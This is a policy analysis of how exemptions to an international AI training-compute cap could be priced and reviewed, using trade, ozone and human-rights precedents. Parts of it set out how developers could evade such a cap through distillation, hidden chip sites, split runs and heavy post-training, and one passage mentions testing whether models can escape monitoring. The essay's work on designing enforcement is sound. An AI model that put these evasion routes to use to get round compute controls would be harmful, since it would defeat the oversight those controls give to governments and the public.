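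It would be better to make members lose more by leaving. If staying were worth 10 or more to the party, perhaps because only members could buy advanced chips, the party would never gain by leaving, and nobody would need to grant it exemptions to keep it in the agreement.

The only option left is to reduce the harm. Conditions such as inspected data, pauses for testing and guarded weights would have to cut it from 20 to below 10 before any exemption could do more good than harm. If they cut it to 6, the earlier table would apply again. If they cut it only to 12, the exemption would still do more harm than good, despite a long list of conditions. Which version fits a training run depends on how much damage the model could do and whether anyone could undo it.

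### How exemptions wear down a limit

In the model, the party's gain in each period does not depend on earlier exemptions, but in practice one exemption can increase the pressure for the next.

Precedent is the most familiar reason. A refused applicant will ask why its case differs from one that succeeded, and reviewers who can't give a good answer will find it hard to keep refusing. The environmental groups that opposed the late exemption for the plastics additive UV-328 feared setting such a precedent. Published reasons help reviewers point to a difference, but applicants can also learn from them which arguments work.

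Applicants may also invest because they expect approval. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* models political pressure on governments as a response to the rules, whereas most models of trade agreements take that pressure as given, and it applies this approach to tariff caps and escape clauses. A developer that expects an exemption might buy chips, hire staff and promise customers a model, and a refusal would then do it more harm.

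Suppose such spending raises every possible gain in the illustration by 2, so gains run from 2 to 12. At a price of 6, the party would now exceed the limit in 60 percent of periods instead of 40. Under a rigid limit, it would leave in 50 percent of periods instead of 30. Expecting an exemption has made the rigid limit harder to keep. Reviewers should therefore ignore money that an applicant spent before approval, and say so in advance.

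An exemption also gives companies less incentive to look for alternatives, as the halon committee feared. The effect depends on how long they expect the exemption to last. A company that must reapply next year, with no guarantee of success, still has a reason to develop a substitute.

Copying by rivals may matter most for AI. *Antidumping Echoing* examines antidumping duties, which governments place on imports they judge unfairly cheap. In its model, a government that cares a great deal about its domestic industry imposes the duty whatever others do, and one that cares very little never does. Governments in between impose it only if a competing importer already has. The data fit this pattern for both long-standing and new users of the duties.

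A government or company that is willing to obey a compute cap might ask for an exemption once its main rival has one. It has more to gain from exceeding the cap if the rival's new model could take its customers or threaten its security. Approving a narrow drug model would probably prompt few such requests, but approving a general-purpose model would very likely prompt them, and reviewers should count those requests as part of the harm of approving it.

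### Evidence from trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) that succeeded it in 1995, give governments several ways to escape their trade commitments. The official one is the Article XIX safeguard, which protects industries seriously injured by a surge of imports. Until 1995, a government that used it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Governments that used another escape, antidumping duties, had no such obligation.

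Governments mostly took easier routes than Article XIX safeguards. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, against more than 2,000 antidumping actions from 1970 onwards. In the United States, safeguard cases never averaged more than 11 a year, while antidumping and related cases peaked at an average of 92. Governments also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales, which avoided the formal rules.

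These counts fit the theory but don't prove it, because antidumping law differs from safeguards in more than the risk of retaliation. It also has a different legal test and can target a single country. A rule change in 1995 gives better evidence. The WTO banned the voluntary limits and removed the right to retaliate during a safeguard's first three years. If the risk of retaliation were decisive, safeguards should have become popular, but they didn't. *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown 2002) tries to explain why. Reducing the risk of retaliation wasn't enough while antidumping law remained easier to use.

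Compensation had already declined by then. Helfer reports Pelc's finding that total use of Article XIX grew over the decades while compensation and retaliation shrank to "a trivial role". Governments relied instead on showing that their circumstances met the criteria for an exception, and other members could challenge those claims. Trade law thus moved from requiring compensation for an exception towards testing whether a government qualified for one, which is much closer to how the Montreal Protocol worked.

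Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether escapes help governments commit themselves. They compared states that had antidumping laws, and so could use the main escape, with states that didn't. States planning to join the WTO may pass such laws in preparation, so Kucik and Reinhardt corrected for this statistically. They found that states with the laws were more likely to join, promised lower maximum tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is the best evidence that an escape can deepen an agreement, although its strength depends on how well the correction worked.

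A looser limit can take the place of exemptions. Many WTO members charge tariffs well below the maximum they have promised, and can raise them up to that maximum without anyone's permission. Kuenzel (2019) found that products with no room for such an increase were nearly five times as likely to face a new investigation for temporary protection in the following year as products with more than 40 percentage points of room. Likewise, a low compute cap would probably lead to more exemption requests than a high one. But a high cap would let every developer use more compute, including those with no good reason to.

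The WTO also shows that strict policing of escapes can lead a member to disable the institution's enforcement. WTO judges often ruled against American antidumping and safeguard measures. According to Bown's *Trump ended WTO dispute settlement. Trade remedies are needed to fix it*, the United States was unhappy with these rulings and ended the whole system of binding dispute settlement in 2019. It remained a WTO member. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* likewise argues that weaker safeguards have made it harder for the major trading countries to keep cooperating.

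The judges may have been right about the law in each case. A strict reviewer still needs to know how much a powerful member will tolerate, which is uncomfortable because the review should depend on evidence. Where one mistaken approval could be catastrophic, reviewers should refuse the exemption even if a member threatens to leave, and let governments deal with that threat by other means.

### Evidence from human rights emergencies

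Some human rights treaties let governments suspend, or "derogate from", certain rights in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the government must tell the United Nations which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end. It may never suspend some rights, including freedom from torture. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to pay compensation, so the main burden is having to disclose the suspension and face the scrutiny that follows.

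In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss studied derogations from this treaty and the European and American human rights conventions. They identified 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a member state had an emergency in a given year and could have derogated, and states did so in only about 20 percent of them. Stable democracies whose courts could review the government were the most likely to derogate and to give details. They argue that these governments expected voters and judges to hold them to account, and wanted to show that the restrictions were lawful and temporary.

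They also found that a country that had derogated once was far more likely to do so again. This looks like the effect of precedent, but long wars and insurgencies would also produce some of this pattern. Autocracies and countries with weak courts tended to keep their derogations in place for years, often without saying which rights they had suspended.

How governments behave during a derogation also depends on who can hold them to account. In a global sample from 1981 to 2008, Neumayer (2013, *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*) found that autocracies violated more rights while derogating, including rights they were never allowed to suspend. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

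The pandemic put many countries under the same kind of emergency at once. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) followed 139 of them from March 2020 to June 2021 and adjusted for infections, deaths and the rule of law. Countries that derogated had an 86 to 89 percent chance of keeping proper time limits on their emergency measures, against about 66 percent for the others. Violations of the rights that states may never suspend did not differ measurably between the two groups, and there was only weak evidence that countries that derogated discriminated less. The comparison doesn't show that derogating caused the better time limits, since governments that intended to be careful may also have been more willing to file the notice.

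*Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) reports that derogations have risen steadily since the mid-2000s and reached a record in 2020, more than twice the 2019 figure. More than 100 countries declared emergencies during the pandemic, but only about 12 percent of the states that could have derogated did so. Not every country that declared an emergency needed to derogate, but some restricted rights without using the escape clause.

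Even a cheap exemption will attract few honest applicants if breaking the rule quietly is cheaper. In the illustration, a party that pays 6 keeps an agreement worth 7. A party that exceeds the limit in secret pays nothing, and loses the 7 only if someone catches it. Applying is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above

6 ÷ 7 ≈ 86 percent

At a price of 3, a 43 percent chance of catching a secret run is enough for exemptions to attract honest applicants. If inspectors catch fewer, the price has to be lower. But with a harm of 6, exemptions improve on a rigid limit that everyone obeys only if the price is above 2. If inspectors catch fewer than about 29 percent of secret runs, a price that high won't attract honest applicants.

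### What an AI developer could pay

No proposed compute cap sets a price for exceeding it. A price would be most useful for revealing how much an applicant really values the run, which reviewers can't easily check. It wouldn't show whether the model was safe, so a developer should have to pass the safety test before discussing payment.

Disclosure is the easiest burden to impose on a developer that uses the exemption. The developer could publish the purpose of the run, its size, the test results and any failures. The derogation studies suggest that disclosure restrains governments mainly where courts or voters can act on it, so the agreement would need inspectors with the power to stop a run. The training method should stay secret, as it does during the review.

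Monetary compensation comes closest to the theory but works badly here. A $10 million fee would deter most hospitals but barely deter a company planning a billion-dollar training run. The money shouldn't go to the states that vote on exemptions. It could go to a separate fund for inspections or for countries without large AI companies, although no fund could compensate people for a catastrophe.

Retaliation is a poor substitute for reviewing claims to an exemption. Maruyama (2023) proposes that WTO judges should not review national security claims, but that countries hurt by the resulting measures should be able to retaliate at once with trade barriers of their own. A similar rule for a compute cap might appeal to governments that won't let anyone inspect a military training run. But the retaliation must not take the form of more compute, because rivals that answered each unreviewed run with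 runs of their own would add to the danger.

Shared access would let other parties use the exempt model, which would compensate them directly and give rivals less reason to request a similar exemption. The health consortium could offer predictions to drug regulators in every member state, with little risk if the weights stay at the guarded site. But sharing a model that finds flaws in software would spread the ability that made the exemption dangerous.

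A developer could also forfeit future compute. If it had to give up one FLOP of lawful training for every FLOP above the cap, the consortium would lose about 22 days of work on its 2,000 chips, because its run of 2.5×10^24 FLOP exceeds the cap by 1.5×10^24. A company with 200,000 of the same chips would lose about five hours for the same run. The forfeit should therefore be a share of the developer's yearly training compute. Five percent would amount to about 18 days for either of them. The agency would have to count parent companies and partners together, or a developer could set up a new company for the exempt run and close it afterwards.

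Requiring a forfeit in exchange for an exemption doesn't cancel the harm, because training fewer small models doesn't make a large one safer. But inspectors can verify the forfeit using the chip counts they already have to make, and nobody receives what is forfeited, so no voting state gains from it by approving the exemption.

A waiting period works in a similar way. After a safeguard on a product ends, trade rules generally stop a government from protecting that product again for as long as the safeguard lasted. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show in a model that such a rule can leave governments better off, because a government that can use a safeguard only occasionally will save it for when it matters most.

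In return for its exemption, it would be reasonable to require the consortium to wait two years before any further exemption and to publish test results and predictions for every member's regulators. The wait would barely affect the consortium if this really is the one large model it needs, but it would severely hold back a developer that planned a series of ever larger models.

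## How a training run differs from a tonne of chemical

Any price or waiting period for an exemption has to reflect the harm that one exempt run could do. Harm was easier to account for under the Montreal Protocol, because each tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage. The Parties could therefore treat exemptions as shares of a total and reduce that total each year.

### Gradual harm and sudden harm

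A training run may not add harm this steadily. A model that can do nine-tenths of the work of designing a dangerous virus might be little use to a terrorist, while one that can do all of it could cause a catastrophe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) says that performance follows training compute "with occasional surprising leaps". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a model can be catastrophically dangerous without doing direct harm, if it can help build a dangerous successor. Barnett warns that people may discover such a threshold only after crossing it.

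Suppose that the largest model anyone has tested took 10^26 FLOP, and that the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next three factors of ten. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP would then cross it with a probability of

log₁₀(2) ÷ 3 ≈ 10 percent

If a training run produces a model that turns out to be safe, a second run of the same size with the same methods and data adds very little risk. Reviewers should then worry most about the size of the largest run, whereas with CFCs they had to worry about the total amount of the chemical.

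There is also evidence that capability grows gradually. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 standard tests. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By the paper's estimates, tripling the compute adds about 0.18 points, a third of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Some harms, such as fraud, also grow with the number of people who use a model. If most AI harm grew gradually like this, reviewers could ration FLOP much as the Parties rationed tonnes.

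But a smooth average doesn't rule out sudden harm. A river can rise at a steady rate and still flood a house only when it reaches the doorstep. Nobody knows whether harm from AI would be gradual or sudden. If reviewers wrongly assume it is sudden, people lose some useful models, but wrongly assuming it is gradual could do irreversible damage. This is a good reason to make exemptions much stricter above the existing frontier, whoever applies.

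Behind the frontier, the same argument supports a looser rule. Developers have already trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the health consortium's run of 2.5×10^24 is unlikely to be the first to cross a danger threshold if it uses older methods and only molecular data. A cap as low as MIRI's therefore needs two standards, one for runs behind the frontier and a much stricter one for runs beyond it. Reviewers would have to measure the frontier by capability, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP.

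### Permanent models and methods

CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so their damage isn't temporary either. But a factory that has put its CFCs into inhalers can't use them again. Unless it has a stockpile, it must apply for more, and the Parties get another chance to refuse. A developer, by contrast, can keep using a finished model without another training run.

A trained model is difficult to take back. Training normally spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even an honest developer might be unable to prove to a rival state that no copy remained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Custody and expiry dates help only if nobody has a secret copy, so exemptions need stricter review before training and can rely less on renewals afterwards.

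A trained model can serve many users for years, which can also reduce the number of exemptions needed. If ten hospital groups wanted similar models, reviewers could ask them to apply together for one run.

Training methods spread too, and nobody can take them back once they do. Anthropic feared this kind of spread when it redacted METR's assessment. If an exempt run revealed a way to halve the compute needed for a given capability, every developer at the 10^24 cap could train a model that used to take 2×10^24 FLOP. Those models could easily do more harm than the exempt one. MIRI's draft would let monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and an exemption from the cap shouldn't lift that restriction.

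### What could replace a larger model

Governments stopped requesting CFCs for inhalers once patients could get CFC-free ones. Requests to train a model for a specific task could end the same way. If someone built a narrow model under the cap that missed no more than 23 percent of serious side effects, the consortium would no longer need its exemption.

It is hard to imagine requests for general capability ending in a similar way. Unlike an asthma patient with a good inhaler, an AI company wants something better when others have it, and each new model raises the standard for the next. This is another reason to refuse exemptions for general capability.

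A proven safety method would remove the reason for forbidding large training runs, just as a way to make CFCs harmless to ozone would have removed the reason for restricting them. The Parties should then raise or lift the cap for everyone who uses the method, instead of granting exemptions one at a time.

No such method exists yet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to pace development by measuring what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures could give good reasons to stop a run, but a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways the tests don't cover.

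### Seven months from 3×10^24 to 10^24 FLOP

The consortium first asked for 3×10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^24. Better training methods might make that exemption unnecessary before the reviewers finished reviewing the request.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress by separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

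where k is the gain from extra compute and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which shared the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

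At that rate, the time needed to close a threefold gap is

ln(3) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.61 years, or about 7.4 months

A methyl bromide nomination took nine or ten months. The consortium waited almost 13 months for its approval. In that time, the compute needed to train an equally good model fell by a factor of seven, from 2.5×10^24 to about 3.6×10^23 FLOP, so by then the consortium could have trained one under the cap.

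The estimate of six is very uncertain. The LLaMA families give different values of k, so estimates range from no progress to a factor of 50 a year. Using only the models with the best methods gives a central estimate of nine. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025, and cites an older estimate of about three for pretraining alone.

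| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 3×10^24 request fits under 10^24 | Time until a 10^25 request fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months |
| 9 times | 6 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 7 months |

The highest figures probably overstate progress at the frontier. A commenter on the *Catch-Up* post argued that some early models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with unusually little compute.

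New methods may also help small runs less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. A cap that keeps runs small might therefore slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. The tests that Ho and colleagues used lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about models trained on molecules. The consortium shouldn't assume that its problem will disappear in seven months.

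### Algorithmic progress at Anthropic

In December 2026, Kaplan said that some of that year's Claude models had advanced the frontier despite taking less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and thinks training compute alone is not enough to judge what a model can do.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects AI to take over more research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much.

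These thresholds trigger legal duties rather than forbid training, but a cap would have the same problem. Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that methods matter a great deal, although it doesn't confirm the sixfold figure. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may still need more compute to build similar models.

### What progress means for refusals and for the cap

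If training methods keep improving and the cap stays fixed, a refusal only delays the applicant, who can eventually train the model within the cap. This is a reason for stricter exemptions. A seven-month delay to a medical model could still lead to deaths, but reviewers can weigh that against the risk of approving the run. An applicant who claims the model can never be built without an exemption should have to explain why better methods won't help.

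Dangerous models also take less compute to train over time. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer at the 10^24 FLOP cap could match what took 6×10^24 FLOP a year earlier, or 3.6×10^25 two years earlier. To hold capability constant, the Parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.7×10^23 after one year and 2.8×10^22 after two. After a little over two and a half years, the cap would reach 10^22, the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft.

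Lowering the cap would also make refusals last. If the cap and the compute needed for the consortium's run both fell sixfold in a year, the run would still need three times the cap. More applicants would need exemptions, because runs that were lawful one year would exceed the cap the next.

The other option is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

| Policy | A refused request for 3×10^24 FLOP | Effect on the cap |
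|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, unrestricted research | Fits under the cap after about seven months | Permits steadily more capable models |
| Cap lowered sixfold a year, unrestricted research | Remains three times too large | Holds capability roughly constant but becomes harder to enforce |
| Fixed cap, effective limits on research | Remains three times too large | Holds capability roughly constant |

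Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. A government could still hide a military research programme, and watching human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems did the research.

Limiting the compute used for research might be easier to verify. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With that formula, the cut that Dean and Larsen use as an example, from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, would slow progress to

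(20 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 58 percent

of its former speed if research labour stayed the same. The sixfold yearly improvement would become slightly less than threefold, and the seven-month wait would become about a year. Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter 15 percent limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an AI-driven explosion in research progress by about a year. They expect that this would probably be too little to prevent the worst outcomes, and would use the time to agree on something more durable.

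Effective research limits would strengthen the case for exempting narrow, well-tested models, because a government couldn't reasonably tell the consortium to wait for a more efficient method while stopping people from finding one. But Barnett would ideally restrict only research that increases general capability, which would leave the consortium free to find better ways of modelling molecules.

### Compute that the count misses

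Inspectors can weigh methyl bromide at the factory or the border. FLOP are harder to count, and Ansari found that the American, European and British approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute use. None had an independent way to tell whether a developer had avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run across several sites.

Post-training can change a model greatly without a new pretraining run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining result than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. The companies measure loss on different data, and test settings differed between models, so small gaps between companies mean little. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards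 more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A FLOP cap that counts every stage still doesn't measure how much capability each one adds.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Suppose that a developer has an exempt model with 50 billion parameters, which took 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, and has it write a trillion tokens for a smaller model with 5 billion parameters:

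| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Training the exempt model | 2.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Writing a trillion tokens with it | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training the smaller model on them | 3×10^22 FLOP |

The developer could report only the last step, training the smaller model, which uses about 1 percent of the total compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate partly because a model's own training run doesn't show how much compute went into it. Reviewers considering an exemption should also count the compute used to train the larger model and generate its answers. That would be far too strict for a model trained on only a few such answers, so the rule would need to set a minimum share of the training data that comes from the larger model.

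A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. The consortium's 2,000 chips perform about 2.5×10^25 operations a year, 25 times the 10^24 cap. The consortium could use all of these operations to run an existing model without breaking the cap. Reviewers should therefore test existing models with plenty of running time before agreeing that an applicant needs a larger one. They should test exempt models the same way, because a dangerous ability might appear only after hours of work on a problem.

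These gaps are a reason for exemptions to limit the finished model's abilities as well as the FLOP used to train it. Dean and Larsen propose a broader count that would also include generating data and running models internally for capabilities research.

### Growers, companies and two leading states

Thousands of growers used methyl bromide, so reviewers could compare one strawberry field with another. No single farm could change the balance of power between countries.

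Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, only a few companies would apply for exemptions, and reviewers might never see two similar cases. Reviewers would also know that a refusal would hurt one country's strongest company. Barnett describes the United States and China as the main developers of AI and the dominant powers, and thinks each could bring its allies into an agreement. That makes an agreement easier to start, but either country could end it by leaving.

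Power was also concentrated under the Montreal Protocol. The United States received about 60 percent of the methyl bromide approved for industrialised countries in 2005, and its threats mattered. But Spain had no military reason to match an American exemption for strawberries, whereas a rival power might respond to an exempt general-purpose model by secretly training its own. Exemptions from a compute cap should therefore be stricter about general capability and favour models whose results both countries can use.

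A low cap would make the applicants more like the growers. At MIRI's price, a run of 1.7×10^23 FLOP would cost about $170,000, which many university departments could afford. If the Parties lowered the cap to that level after a year, reviewers would get many more applications, but also many more that resembled each other. Standard presumptions like those for methyl bromide would then be fairer and save a lot of work.

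### Enforcement as the necessary compute falls

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. As the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. The other two tasks remain feasible because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few companies make new ones.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that is visible from above. In the satellite study they cite, a classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it, though only four were that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The times below assume the same chip speed as for the consortium:

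| Hidden H100s | Visible from outside | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Days to match that model after a year of sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 3 | Half a day |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial chillers | 29 | 5 |
| 100 | Almost nothing | 289 | 48 |

MIRI's cap is hard to enforce from the start, since 1,000 well-hidden chips could reach it in a month. After two years of sixfold progress a year, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 50 days. Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than the published research suggests.

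Developers could also spread a run over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size above which clusters must be monitored, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. Each measure would affect more people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

The December disclosure made some people more pessimistic. One reader replying to backslashN concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners of a pause had assumed, so the pause couldn't last as long. Another said the length of a pause depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods. That would take about four years on the consortium's 2,000 chips, so a hidden project would need a much larger site, which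 would be easier to find.

Weaker enforcement is a reason to make exemptions easier to get for narrow runs that pass the safety test. If a hospital group trains its model secretly in a container instead, inspectors can't check its data. Permission for dangerous runs should not be easier to get, even if inspectors might miss a secret one, because approval would give the developer legal access to far more chips than it could hide.
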